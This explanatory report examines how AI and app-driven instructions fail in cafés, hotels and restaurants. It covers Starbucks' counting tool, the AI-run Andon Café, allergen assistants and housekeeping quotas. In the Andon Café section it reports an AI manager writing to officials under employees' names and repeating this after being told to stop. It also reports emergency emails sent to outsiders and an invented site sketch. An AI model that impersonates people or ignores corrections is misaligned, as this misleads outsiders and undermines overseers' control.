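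Starbucks' inventory system shows how much an AI tool's performance in tests can differ from its performance in stores. Baristas pointed an iPad at the backroom shelves, and software called Automated Counting tallied the coffee, milk and syrup. It was meant to cut an hour's work to 10 or 12 minutes, according to GeekWire's *Starbucks scrapped an AI inventory tool and left a Seattle-area startup blindsided*. The supplier, NomadGo, advertised 99% accuracy, and its software reached that figure in controlled tests. Starbucks then put it into about 11,300 stores. Stanciuc (2026), in *Why the Starbucks AI inventory tool failed at full scale*, describes a fridge whose reflections made the software count five cartons of oat milk as ten. Cunningham reported for Reuters that the app also confused similar kinds of milk or missed them altogether.

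Accuracy on a test is the share of the tester's chosen examples that a system gets right. It carries over to a store only if the store resembles the test. High accuracy on each product can still mean low accuracy on the whole count. If a system counts each product correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it counts all 100 products in a store correctly is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

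Uptime is the share of time that a system is running and able to respond. Starbucks also had trouble with uptime, since stores with patchy Wi-Fi could lose a count halfway through. But a barista notices a lost count at once, while a wrong count, such as ten cartons of oat milk, can look plausible.

Safety concerns harm, so a very reliable system can still be unsafe if one of its rare mistakes is about an allergen, and an unreliable system can be fairly safe if its mistakes only leave a store short of syrup.

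Instructions and deliveries depend on stock counts. Rogelberg (2026), in *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*, quotes Carl Addison, a shift supervisor near Seattle, who said that when the company's AI stock-counting app overcounted a product, his store did not get enough of it, and that the app "got less accurate over time". Starbucks told NomadGo in April 2026 that it was dropping the tool, and told its baristas in May. Starbucks says the tool fell short, though it also passed on comments from baristas who thought it had improved stocktaking. NomadGo's chief executive, David Greschler, blamed a change of leadership and strategy, so the errors may not be the whole explanation.

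### Right by the data, wrong on the floor

An instruction can follow correctly from the software's data and rules and still be wrong. For example, if a hotel guest checks out by phone but stays in the room to finish a call, the hotel's software may list the room as empty and dirty. The housekeeping app, which puts checkouts first, then sends the nearest free attendant, who finds the guest still inside. A better ranking algorithm would still send her there because the software lists the room as empty.

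The software acts on a record of the building, which may be late, as when front desk staff in Spektor and colleagues' study entered requests an hour late. The record may also have no place for a fact such as a broken lift, or it may be accurate when the software issues an instruction but out of date by the time somebody reads that instruction.

This makes some errors hard to find from the office. An auditor who checked whether the app had applied its rules correctly to its data would find nothing wrong with the visit to the guest in the towel, and would have to ask the attendant to discover the error.

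### A café with an AI manager

The fullest public account of wrong instructions in hospitality comes from Andon Café, which opened in Stockholm's Vasastan district in mid-April 2026. Andon Labs, an AI safety and research startup based in San Francisco, put an AI agent named Mona in charge of almost everything except making and serving the coffee. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, an Associated Press story, reports that Andon initially told the agent to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the operational details by itself and ask for new tools if it needed them. Mona ran on Google's Gemini model at first, and sent the baristas their instructions through Slack, the workplace messaging service.

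Mona did a good deal well. It arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also hired sensibly. About 30 people answered its job advertisement, which said in the first line that an AI was doing the hiring, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop*. Mona passed over applicants who had PhDs or worked in tech and interviewed Kajetan Grzelczak, who had been making coffee for four years. A woman from Andon who lives nearby looks after the till and the technical side, but she rarely comes in because the experiment is meant to have Mona manage without her.

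A screen in the café showed that Mona had started on March 15 with 300,000 kronor, about $28,000, and had 18,486 kronor left less than three months later. The Associated Press put the starting amount at a little over $21,000, and reported in May that the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales. Much of the spending was on one-time set-up costs, so the balance is a poor guide to the quality of Mona's daily instructions.

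By November 12, 2026, the café had still not made a profit. It recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). On many of those days, Mona's token costs (the charges for the text the model reads and writes) equalled or exceeded the takings. A café with so few customers would probably lose money under a human manager too, and would also have to pay the manager's salary.

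### Missing information

Mona, the AI that manages a Stockholm café, runs about every 30 minutes and is inactive in between, according to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026). If a supplier cancels a delivery at a random moment, the message waits about 15 minutes on average before Mona can act on it, and Mona's earlier instructions stand until then. This delay hardly matters for a napkin order, but it could matter a lot to a barista with a queue.

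Companies can also fail to pass information to each other. Greschler said that software like NomadGo's struggles whenever the stock changes, and that retraining it for holiday cups or limited-time packaging could take up to six weeks. GeekWire reports that NomadGo's developers sometimes learned about new packaging only when it reached the shelves. By the time the software could recognise a holiday cup, much of the holiday season might be over. NomadGo could have learned about the cups sooner through an email from Starbucks, but not by improving its model.

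Mona often messaged the baristas outside working hours, which Daily Sabah describes as a workplace taboo in Sweden. A message about the next morning's bread, for example, may be accurate but still inappropriate to send to someone who is at home having dinner. Mona may not have had the baristas' hours in its input when it wrote the messages. It may also have had the hours but given them no weight, in which case the fault was in its objective.

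### A badly chosen objective

Grzelczak wanted a proper fridge for sandwiches. Mona compared prices and bought a cheaper cold plate. The café then made sandwiches ahead of time, and they went bad before anyone bought them. When Grzelczak pointed this out, Mona agreed to stop.

The cold plate was the right choice if the aim was to spend as little as possible on equipment. But the café's aim was to make money, so the cost of wasted food mattered too. If the fridge cost 4,000 kronor more and saved five sandwiches a day, each with 40 kronor of ingredients, it would have paid for the difference in 20 days. The fridge is clearly better with these invented figures, but at a café that sells very few sandwiches it might never pay for itself. It took a barista to suggest making sandwiches to order, which in that case was better than using either appliance.

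The canned tomatoes are a clearer case of an instruction that didn't fit the situation. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too fast, so Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the café's fresh sandwiches, according to Andon's own account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). Canned tomatoes solve the spoilage problem, but they don't belong in a sandwich.

An agent with too narrow an objective can also choose means that its owner would forbid. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon employees, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. After someone told it to stop, it did the same thing under a different colleague's name. It may have applied the correction only to the first colleague, or the correction may no longer have been in its context window.

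### Lost memory

Mona ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a tiny café. The baristas put the oddest purchases, which also included nine litres of coconut milk, on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them. On some days Mona ordered far too much bread, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadlines, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson, of Andon's technical staff, thought the likely cause was Mona's limited context window. Once earlier orders drop out of it, she said, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past".

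Ordinary software has handled this problem for decades. A stock program keeps the number of napkins in a database until someone changes it, and can show that number whenever anyone orders more. An agent could use such a program too, but it would need access to one and would have to check it before each order.

An agent can save a rule and still fail to apply it, as happened at Andon's shop in San Francisco. An agent named Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, manages the shop, which sells books, candles and games. Luna wrote an attendance policy, then lost track of it while one worker turned up late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training for months but took no contractual action. Andon eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether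 the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon reviewed and carried out.

The attendance policy was already available to Luna, so a larger memory would not necessarily have helped. Luna needed a prompt to check the policy, and a simple rule that retrieved it whenever someone clocked in late would have provided one. The lapse may have helped the worker. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon, said that a human boss would probably have fired the person much sooner.

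In Stockholm, Mona booked an event for 150 people and did not tell the staff. A count of wrong instructions would not include this failure, because there was no instruction. To measure how reliable its system is, a hotel or café therefore has to count the times staff needed an instruction and did not get one, as well as check the instructions they received. Software logs make it much easier to check the instructions staff received than to find the missing ones.

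### Poor grasp of the physical place

In the first week of stocking the café, Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff said they could not cook the eggs, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

The two mistakes have somewhat different causes. A list of the kitchen's equipment could have prevented the order. Mona already had the information that there was no stove when it made the suggestion about the oven, and avoiding that mistake required recognizing that eggs can burst when heated quickly in their shells. The suggestion was also the more serious mistake because it could have burned someone, while the order only cost some money.

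Mona also scheduled a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday. The driver had no door code, no key and nowhere to leave the boxes. An address and a time are enough to complete an order form, which has no field for who will open the door. A human manager might make the same mistake once, but is unlikely to repeat it after having to wait outside a locked café.

The baristas could stop the eggs from going into the oven because they would have had to carry out Mona's suggestion themselves. The delivery, however, went wrong without any action by staff. Errors that need no staff action are more likely to get through, and an agent with a payment card and an email account can make many of them.

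### Invented facts

A language model can produce a confident answer even when it lacks the facts. When Mona applied for the outdoor seating permit, it sent the police a sketch of the street outside, which it had never seen, and they returned the application for revision. In an earlier experiment, for which Andon supplied a vending machine, the AI in charge invented people and meetings, according to PC Gamer's *Google AI bot put in charge of Swedish coffee shop*. Mona also sent the café's suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" when it needed to undo an order. Willison objects that neither the police nor the suppliers had agreed to take part, and he wants a person to check any action that affects outsiders.

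Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests them on factual questions about business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. The firm takes the questions a model did not get right and calculates the share it answered wrongly instead of declining or answering in part. It calls this share the hallucination rate.

The lowest guess rate in late 2026 was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). The firm's November report on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave a rate of 59% at maximum effort.

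The guess rate counts only the questions that a model did not answer correctly, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is not its share of wrong answers overall. The most accurate model may not have the lowest guess rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67. Since the net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, Fable 5.2 must have answered about 12% of all the questions wrongly and left about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. Its guess rate is therefore about 12 out of 21, or 57%.

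Whether a café should prefer a model that knows more but guesses more often to one that guesses less depends on what happens when the tool gives no answer. If a barista can check a recipe card in ten seconds, "I don't know" causes only a short delay, while a wrong answer wastes a drink. If nobody else on shift knows how to clear a jammed machine, a model that knows more may be worth some wrong guesses. A low guess rate alone isn't a good reason to choose a model, because a model that declined every question would have a guess rate of zero.

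The test measures recall of facts, and a staff assistant that looks things up in the company's own recipes should make fewer such errors. The test also has little to do with most of what went wrong in Stockholm, where Mona could still have sent a driver to a locked door even with a guess rate of zero.

### A changed model

Grzelczak found that his AI manager, Mona, changed a few weeks into the job. At first it was flexible, answered whenever, and did not push. By June it was checking stock down to the box and asking why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns and whether anyone had tried to sell them some. As far as he could tell, it changed because Andon had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT 5.5 to compare how the two ran the place.

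His explanation is plausible, because two models can treat the same request quite differently. But the café was also running out of money. With 18,486 kronor left, a manager has good reason to count boxes and push bun sales, so the old model might have become stricter too. To separate the effect of the new model from that of the money shortage, Andon could give both models the same day's records and compare their instructions.

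The stricter manager was not clearly more reliable. When the reporter from Nextgov/FCW visited, most of the menu was unavailable, and Grzelczak said that Mona had not ordered any cinnamon buns. Yet Mona also asked why customers weren't buying buns.

A new model can also improve matters. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guess rate at maximum effort fell from 92% to 51% when OpenAI replaced its previous model with GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis changed its questions in October, so these two figures are not comparable with the later ones. A change in either direction can reach staff overnight without any change to the screen. A barista who has learned which of the old model's suggestions to double-check then has to learn again, and an employer needs some control over when the model changes.

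### What one café can show

Andon Café shows that errors of these kinds, such as the delivery to the locked door, happen in a real business. It also gives some idea of how the errors arise and which ones staff can catch.

The evidence from the café cannot show how often Mona makes errors. Nobody has published the number of instructions that Mona has given, so the order for 120 eggs might be one bad order in 20 or one in 2,000. The Hall of Shame leaves out the sensible purchases. There is also no café with a human manager and the same budget for comparison, and human managers also forget to tell staff about events. The baristas are unusual because they answered an advertisement that told them an AI was hiring. Gemini and GPT 5.5 each ran the café for only part of the period, so even a complete list of errors would combine those of two models.

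Most of the early stories come from Andon, which has an interest in how they sound. The company has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and says it is preparing for organisations that AI runs autonomously. In September 2026 it announced that it was opening up its platform, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) saw no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop except to market the startup, and admitted that his article was helping to do that.

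It is unclear which way this interest would bias the evidence. A profitable café would advertise the platform, but stories about exploding eggs attract press coverage and support the case for testing agents, which is Andon's business. The most useful evidence is therefore what visitors could check, such as the missing buns and the balance on the wall. A log of every instruction, with the baristas' note on whether each one was right, would be more useful than all the anecdotes, and a café with two or three staff could easily keep one.

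### Small error rates at 3,000 tickets a month

Even a very reliable system makes a noticeable number of mistakes if it gives enough instructions. Suppose a hotel's housekeeping app issues 3,000 tickets a month, or about 100 a day, each an instruction to clean a room or bring a guest something. The expected number of wrong tickets is the total multiplied by the error rate, *p*. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong ticket in a day is 1 − (1 − *p*)^100.

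| Share of tickets that are wrong | Wrong tickets in a month | Chance of at least one in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150 | 99% |
| 1% | 30 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.3 | 1% |

In a hotel that issues about 100 tickets a day, a system that is right 99% of the time sends someone on a pointless errand about once a day. A chain of 100 such hotels would have about 3,000 wrong tickets a month, and would still have about 300 if it cut the error rate to 0.1%.

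Whether 30 wrong tickets a month are tolerable depends on the consequences of each one. If each wastes ten minutes, together they waste five hours. A supervisor who spent 30 seconds checking each of the month's 3,000 tickets would need 25 hours, so the hotel would do better to accept the errors. Checking would be worth the time if a few of the 30 could injure someone.

Low error rates also make it harder to notice when a system gets worse. Suppose an update doubles the rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, so the hotel gets six wrong tickets a month on average instead of three. Even at the old rate, it would get six or more in about one month out of twelve by chance, so a manager who saw six could reasonably put it down to bad luck.

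Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If the link between the front desk and the app fails for a morning, 30 tickets may go wrong before lunch and none for the rest of the month. The monthly error rate would still be 1%, but attendants who could easily handle one wasted trip a day would spend that morning going to rooms that guests had not left.

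## Harm to guests and to staff

Wrong housekeeping tickets waste time but usually hurt no one. A hazard is a condition that can lead to injury, illness or loss, and harm is the injury, illness or loss itself. For example, an open jar of peanut butter beside a blender is a hazard. If some gets into a drink and someone with a peanut allergy has a reaction, the reaction is the harm.

Harm and unreliability are separate, and a hotel or restaurant can have either without the other, as these invented examples show.

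| | Nobody is harmed | Somebody is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction fits the situation | An app sends an attendant to an empty, dirty room next door | Every room on an attendant's list needs cleaning, but the list is so long that she injures her shoulder |
| The instruction does not fit | An app sends an attendant to a room that a colleague has just cleaned | A headset tells a barista that a drink containing hazelnut has no nuts in it |

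The injured shoulder is the easiest of these harms to overlook, because a reliability check covers one instruction at a time and strain builds up over a whole shift. Suppose a hotel cuts the time it allows for an ordinary room from 30 minutes to 28. A supervisor might well agree that 28 minutes is enough for any one room, but over 14 rooms the attendant loses a total of 28 minutes, more than two ten-minute breaks. The hotel could have every room ready on time, every day, while the people cleaning them got hurt. Similarly, the truck drivers under electronic monitoring kept to their hours more often but also crashed more often.

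### What can hurt a guest

Public reports of staff-directing software injuring a guest are scarce, so the following examples mostly illustrate what could happen.

Kitchen screens track cooking time, but chicken is safe only when the middle is hot enough. If a supplier sends thicker fillets than usual, the time on the screen may be too short, and a cook whose order is blinking red has a reason to serve the chicken anyway. An AI manager can also create a storage hazard by booking a delivery at the wrong time. Mona, the agent that runs Andon Café, booked one for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, and the driver could not get in. If the boxes had held milk and the driver had left them on the doorstep, customers might have been served it after it had sat unrefrigerated.

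Burger King's software can talk an employee through cleaning a milkshake machine. If such software leaves out the final rinse, or the employee misses that step because a customer arrives, the next customer may drink sanitiser. A hotel clerk might also ask an assistant which shampoo suits a guest with a fragrance allergy. *Using a Large Language Model Chatbot for Allergen Avoidance Counseling* tested GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, on skin allergies of this kind, and some of the products the model recommended could have set off a related allergy.

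At a bar, an AI system may cause harm by prompting staff to sell more drinks. The till records four drinks on a table's bill, but not whether four people had one each or one person had all four. A bartender who can see that a customer is drunk should ignore a suggestion to offer them a larger glass.

In a hotel, a wrong instruction can let someone into a guest's room. If a room is wrongly listed as vacant, an attendant may walk in on a guest who is getting dressed. When a clerk asks an assistant how to replace a lost key card, it should remind the clerk to check identification first, because the person requesting the card may be someone the guest is trying to avoid.

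The task list is a privacy hazard because it shows which rooms are empty and when guests want theirs cleaned. A thief who found an attendant's lost phone could use the list to choose which rooms to steal from. If a tablet on the counter reads out a guest's name, room number and allergy, other people in the queue can hear them.

### A question about hazelnuts at a busy counter

Companies already sell headset assistants that answer questions about allergens. SoundHound AI launched one for restaurant employees, Employee Assist, in 2023, and its co-founder James Hom promised "the right information every time". Russell's *Peet's Coffee deploys AI-powered voice agent for employees* reports that Peet's is putting the product into its US cafés as BaristAI. Baristas can ask it about drink recipes and nutrition.

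The following example is invented and does not describe either company's product. It shows how a guest could get a wrong answer even if the assistant worked as designed.

1. A guest with a hazelnut allergy asks whether the chocolate milkshake is safe for her. Eight people are waiting behind her.
2. The worker, who started last week, asks the headset whether the chocolate shake has nuts in it. She does not mention the allergy, so the assistant receives a question about a recipe rather than about a guest's safety.
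3. The assistant looks up the recipe, which lists milk, ice cream and chocolate sauce. The entry for the sauce lists no nuts.
4. The café switched to a cheaper sauce on Monday, and the new one contains hazelnut. The new bottles are already on the counter, but nobody will update the recipe until Friday.
5. The assistant replies that the recipe contains no nuts.
6. The worker tells the guest that she'll be fine.

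If an assistant tells a worker through a headset that "the recipe contains no nuts" and the worker tells the guest "You'll be fine," the worker has made a stronger claim than the assistant did. The assistant described only a document, and a careful guest who heard that answer might ask how old the document is. Instead, the guest hears what sounds like assurance from someone who knows the kitchen, and can't tell that it is based on the assistant's answer.

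The worker could have found the hazelnut by reading the bottle or asking the colleague who unpacked the new sauce on Monday. SoundHound AI advertises that employees using its product need not take off their gloves, look in a manual or distract a colleague. This saves time on most questions, but in the example any of those interruptions could have prevented the mistake.

Staff may also trust the instructions they hear through a headset more than they should. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found that people follow wrong advice from automated systems because they miss signs of error or think the system's judgement is better than their own, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

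Even when a recipe is up to date, a trace of one food can get into another. This is called cross-contact, and it is a hazard whether or not staff wear headsets. If the last customer had a hazelnut shake and nobody washed the blender properly, the next shake is dangerous to a guest with a hazelnut allergy, even if its recipe is correct. *Parents Push for Restaurant Allergy Ratings After Inquest Into Daughter's Cross-Contact Death* (Bloom, 2026) reports on a family whose daughter died from a contaminated milkshake and who now want restaurants to carry allergy safety ratings.

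Restaurants also make many allergen mistakes without AI. *Food Allergy and Foodservice* surveyed people affected by food allergies about near misses, such as ordering a dish that was supposed to be safe and finding the allergen in it. In a sample of people who were easy to recruit, 61% reported near misses, compared with 46% in a sample from the general population. Guests often have to rely on what staff tell them, because the rules on declaring ingredients are weaker for restaurant meals than for packaged food.

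A headset could therefore make guests safer. A new employee does better with a current recipe than by guessing, and the assistant could be set to ask whether the guest has an allergy before it answers. The benefit depends largely on how quickly the assistant receives recipe changes. If the café in the example had required staff to update the recipe before opening the new sauce, the assistant would have warned the worker.

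The harm also depends on the type of error. Suppose two assistants are each 98% accurate, getting 20 out of 1,000 allergen questions wrong. The first assistant's errors are all false warnings, which cost the restaurant a few sales, but the second misses an allergen 20 times, which could put 20 people in hospital.

### Tests of language models on allergens and food safety

Researchers have mostly tested how well language models answer questions about food from their training alone, whereas a restaurant's assistant should look up the recipe. The tests are still useful because an assistant may rely on its training when the recipe doesn't cover the question.

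*MSI-Bench* (2026) comes closest to a busy counter because its voice assistants have to keep track of several speakers. In one example, two people order a takeaway together. Liu Fang wants steamed sea bass and can't have peanuts, while Zhiqiang wants kung pao chicken, which usually contains them. OpenAI's GPT-Audio placed the order correctly. A smaller model, MiMo-Audio 7B, confirmed the order correctly to the customers but submitted one that swapped their dishes and excluded peanuts from both. Excluding peanuts from both dishes partly offset the swap, since Liu Fang would have received kung pao chicken without peanuts. A single example can't show how often this happens, but it shows that customers can get the wrong meal even when the confirmation they hear is correct.

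In *Efficacy of Large Language Models in Providing Evidence-Based Patient Education*, dietitians rated language models' answers about coeliac disease, in which gluten damages the gut, lower than gastroenterologists did. The paper suggests that the answers were accurate in broad medical terms but may have lacked the practical detail that dietitians look for, such as how to avoid cross-contamination or read a label. Restaurant staff need that detail most. The International AI Safety Report found that even leading models give confident wrong answers "at significant rates".

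In an experiment by Niszczota and Rybicka, which *Large language models in clinical nutrition* describes, ChatGPT wrote diets for people with food allergies. It left out the allergen in most cases but included almond milk in nut-free diets. Most waiters would notice this mistake, at least if they read the answer slowly. They would be much less likely to notice an allergen in a sauce whose name doesn't indicate it. *From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition* warns that errors in AI dietary advice can go unnoticed because the text is familiar and well written.

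An assistant also needs to recognise dangers that nobody has asked about. A cook might send it a photo of a tub of cream and ask for a sauce recipe, without noticing that the cream is out of date. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) tested models on everyday requests with hidden risks, including expired food. The models often missed the risk and helped. Some noticed it but gave a vague warning, which a cook in a hurry would probably ignore. Others, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, at times refused without explaining what was unsafe.

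AI can also introduce errors before the shift starts, in the documents staff work from. Hamlett (2026), in *Can Chatbots Develop Food-Safety Programs?*, had ChatGPT write a supply chain checklist, a pest control programme and an internal audit programme. Using ChatGPT saved time, but the documents contained enough inaccuracies that an expert needed to review them carefully. A small restaurant that skipped this review could follow a faulty checklist for months.

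Asking a model the same question several times can expose some of its mistakes. In *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition*, Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini (2026) consider single answers about ingredients unreliable, so they repeat each question and calculate a confidence score from the answers, with a web lookup as a fallback. This is a good way to catch random errors, but it would not have helped the guest with the hazelnut allergy. The assistant would have found no nuts in the old recipe each time it checked, and the repeated answers would have made it look more certain.

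In the same paper, Izzard and colleagues estimate from a sample of 233 recipes that 100 recipes use about 174 different ingredients. At five minutes per label, someone at a café with 100 menu items could read every label in less than 15 hours. After that, staff would only need to check what had changed.

### Housekeepers' accounts of HotSOS

Most public testimony about harm to staff concerns housekeeping, and three housekeepers described the HotSOS app to Proof News. Elsa Roldan, who is 64, pushed a heavy cart of towels, toilet paper and glasses onto crowded lifts as the app sent her from floor to floor. She lost time she might otherwise have spent on a bathroom break or a protein shake for lunch. Her union later won back the freedom to choose the order of her rooms.

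Luz Nuñez's main complaint is the quota. A "do not disturb" sign used to give her extra time in the next room, to dust behind the headboards or above the bathroom mirror. Now the app assigns her another room instead. "The phone doesn't know how dirty the room is," she said. The credits take no account of children who have wet the bed, or of guests who come back from the Coachella music festival covered in glitter.

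Nuñez used to regularly take the ten-minute break that California law requires for every four hours of work. Now she logs the break in the app but keeps cleaning, a little more slowly, because she is afraid of missing her 420 credits. A manager who checked the log would wrongly conclude that she had taken every break.

A full workload can lead an attendant to skip a break even if nobody tells her to. If a credit is a minute and a paid shift is eight hours, 420 credits leave 60 minutes for everything else. Two breaks take 20 of them, which leaves 40 for walking, restocking the cart and rooms that take longer than planned. An attendant who runs three minutes over on each of 14 half-hour rooms uses 42 minutes, which is already more than the 40 available, without counting any walking or restocking.

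Flores, the housekeeper who finds the app useful, used to harvest crops in the sun for the minimum wage, and housekeeping pays better. She also likes being able to reach her supervisor by pressing a button. The software may also prevent strain, since an attendant who can request a sheet by phone doesn't have to walk to the linen room.

These three accounts show how the same product can be a burden to one worker and a convenience to another, but they are too few to show how common either experience is. A researcher could measure some of what they describe, such as breaks that are logged but not taken.

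The app's vendor, Amadeus, claims that it saves $166 per room per year, or nearly $50,000 for a hotel with 300 rooms, through "increased number of rooms cleaned, incidents prevented and paper printing eliminated". Preventing incidents and eliminating printing do not harm attendants, but cleaning more rooms could. A 10% rise in productivity would take an attendant from 14 rooms a day to between 15 and 16. She might manage this without working faster if the app saved her 45 minutes of walking, although she would be making more beds. Otherwise, she would have to hurry or skip her breaks. Amadeus' headline figures do not show how much of the increase comes from less walking and how much from faster work or missed breaks.

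Brian Justie, a senior research analyst at the UCLA Labor Center, is generally sceptical of such claims. He told Proof News that workplace apps often speed up work, raise quotas and make jobs "a little bit worse", while workers rarely get higher wages. Carlos Aramayo, who leads a hotel workers' union in Massachusetts and Rhode Island, told a US Senate committee that, if given free rein, these programs manage a housekeeper's day "in ways that no human would".

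### Sent alone to a risky room

A housekeeping app can also send a woman alone to a room where a guest has harassed one of her colleagues. The app may have no field for recording the incident. A dispatcher who took the colleague's call would probably send two people or a security guard. If the app assigns rooms automatically and hides the rest of the list, the next attendant may not find out about the harassment until she is inside the room.

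A hotel could add a warning that two people must enter a room together, and give both of them full credit for the room. Without full credit, an attendant who is behind on her quota has a reason to go in alone. The warning should show what staff have to do without showing the accusation to everyone with a phone, because the accusation is private and could be mistaken.

Location tracking is a harder choice because it lets managers follow an attendant all day but can also help the hotel reach her faster in an emergency. The Las Vegas union had the app's GPS turned off. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) cites research in which monitoring gave women in gig work a greater sense of safety. A panic button that sends the attendant's location only when she presses it would offer much of this protection without constant tracking.

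### Injury rates among housekeepers

Hotel housekeeping is dangerous work with or without an app. *Occupational injury disparities in the US hotel industry* (2010) analysed three years of injury logs from five unionised hotel companies, covering 2,865 injuries over 55,327 worker-years. (A worker-year is one person working for one year.)

| Group | Injuries per 100 worker-years |
|---|---|
| All hotel employees | 5.2 |
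| Housekeepers | 7.9 |
| Hispanic housekeepers | 10.6 |
| Housekeepers, strain injuries and similar disorders only | 3.2 |
| Housekeepers, sudden injuries only | 3.9 |
| Kitchen workers, sudden injuries only | 4.0 |

At 7.9 per 100, a hotel with 40 housekeepers would have about three injuries a year, on average. In 2011, about 306 of every 10,000 American housekeepers had an injury or illness that kept them off work, three times the rate for all occupations, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations. This rate is lower than the hotel study's because it leaves out people who missed no work.

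The strain comes from ordinary tasks. CDC's *Safety and Health Among Hotel Cleaners* lists bending, pushing carts and making beds, and California Department of Industrial Relations' *Preventing Musculoskeletal Injuries in Housekeepers* (2018) adds sweeping, scrubbing and mopping. An app that directs this work can change how many beds an attendant makes in a day, how far she pushes the cart and how long she rests between tasks.

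The hotel study cannot show whether apps do this, because it recorded injuries and jobs but not software, and it dates from years before Roldan's hotel replaced her clipboard. However, the injury rate was about twice as high at three of the companies as at the other two. Some of the gap may come from differences in the rooms or in how willing staff were to report injuries. But if part of it comes from workloads, employers have a good deal of control over how many people get hurt, and software that sets workloads could raise or lower the rate.

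### Whether the software adds to injuries and stress

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of housekeepers' injuries with and without an app. Spektor and colleagues wrote in their 2023 review that there was little empirical research on how algorithmic management affects hospitality workers, and argued that many of its effects may depend on management, training and how a hotel introduces the software. If they are right, a single figure for an app's effect would average results from quite different workplaces.

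The housekeepers' accounts are the most direct evidence from hospitality. Nuñez says she stopped resting when the quota came in, and she is well placed to know why. But she cannot know whether she would have hurt her back under the old system, and her account does not show how many of her colleagues also stopped resting.

Research on warehouses is more extensive. Cheon and Erickson's 2025 study of Amazon warehouses drew on two years of fieldwork, in which they followed workers' online communities and interviewed 16 workers. Amazon tracks work through handheld devices and through barcodes on products and workers' badges. The study found that the system's records did not always match the work people had done, and somebody then had to sort out the differences. Workers also had "tricks" for getting round the tracking. This kind of study can show how a target changes what people do, and Nuñez's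 logged breaks seem to be a similar case. It cannot provide an injury rate, partly because 16 people are far too few.

Cheon and Erickson draw on an older idea from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory where machine operators made a game of beating their quotas. The operators sped up their machines to win, and neither the extra pay nor pressure from managers fully explained why. A quota can raise the pace of work even where nobody fears punishment, so a hotel that promises never to discipline slow attendants may not have removed the hazard.

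In a 2024 briefing, McDonald, Laundon and Williams make a stronger claim about injuries. Amazon had workers compete to fulfil orders in a video game called Mission Racer, and according to the briefing, their injury rate was "consequently" twice that of other private industries. The figure comes from a 2019 report, and the comparison doesn't show that the game caused the higher rate. Private industry includes accountants and software developers, who would get hurt less than warehouse workers even if Amazon had no games or targets. A fairer test would compare warehouses that do the same work with and without the game.

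The evidence on stress is somewhat better. Daniel Ravid's meta-analysis, which covered workers such as call centre staff and police officers, linked monitoring to higher stress. The correlation could partly reflect employers monitoring jobs that are already stressful. McDonald and colleagues mention a likely source of stress in restaurants, where some apps have customers rate individual waiters on things the waiters can't control, such as the quality of the food.

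Official statistics are unlikely to show whether these apps increase injuries among staff. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026), which covers 2025, relies on reports from employers, who do not have to state whether an app chose the worker's route. Workers who are afraid of missing a quota may also not report minor injuries, in which case an app could increase injuries while reducing the official count.

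If an app raised housekeepers' injury rate by a fifth, from 7.9 to about 9.5 per 100 worker-years, an experiment would need roughly 5,500 worker-years with the app and another 5,500 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual level of statistical significance. A hotel with 100 housekeepers would need more than a century to supply both. A large chain could do it in a year or two by introducing the app at a random half of its hotels first.

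A single hotel could learn something much sooner by measuring what comes before an injury. It could alternate weekly between two versions of the app and record how far attendants push their carts and how much pain they report at the end of a shift. It would also have to ask them anonymously whether they sat down during their breaks.

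## Human oversight: who can oversee, and under what conditions

Injury figures can take years to reveal a dangerous system, so hotels and restaurants rely mostly on people to notice a bad instruction and stop it. Human oversight means that a person can notice, understand and stop or correct what a system does. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that an employer must set this up deliberately by giving somebody the task, training them for it and fitting it into the organisation. The baristas in Stockholm kept the eggs out of the high-speed oven only because somebody there knew what would happen to them.

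### Approving, watching and setting rules

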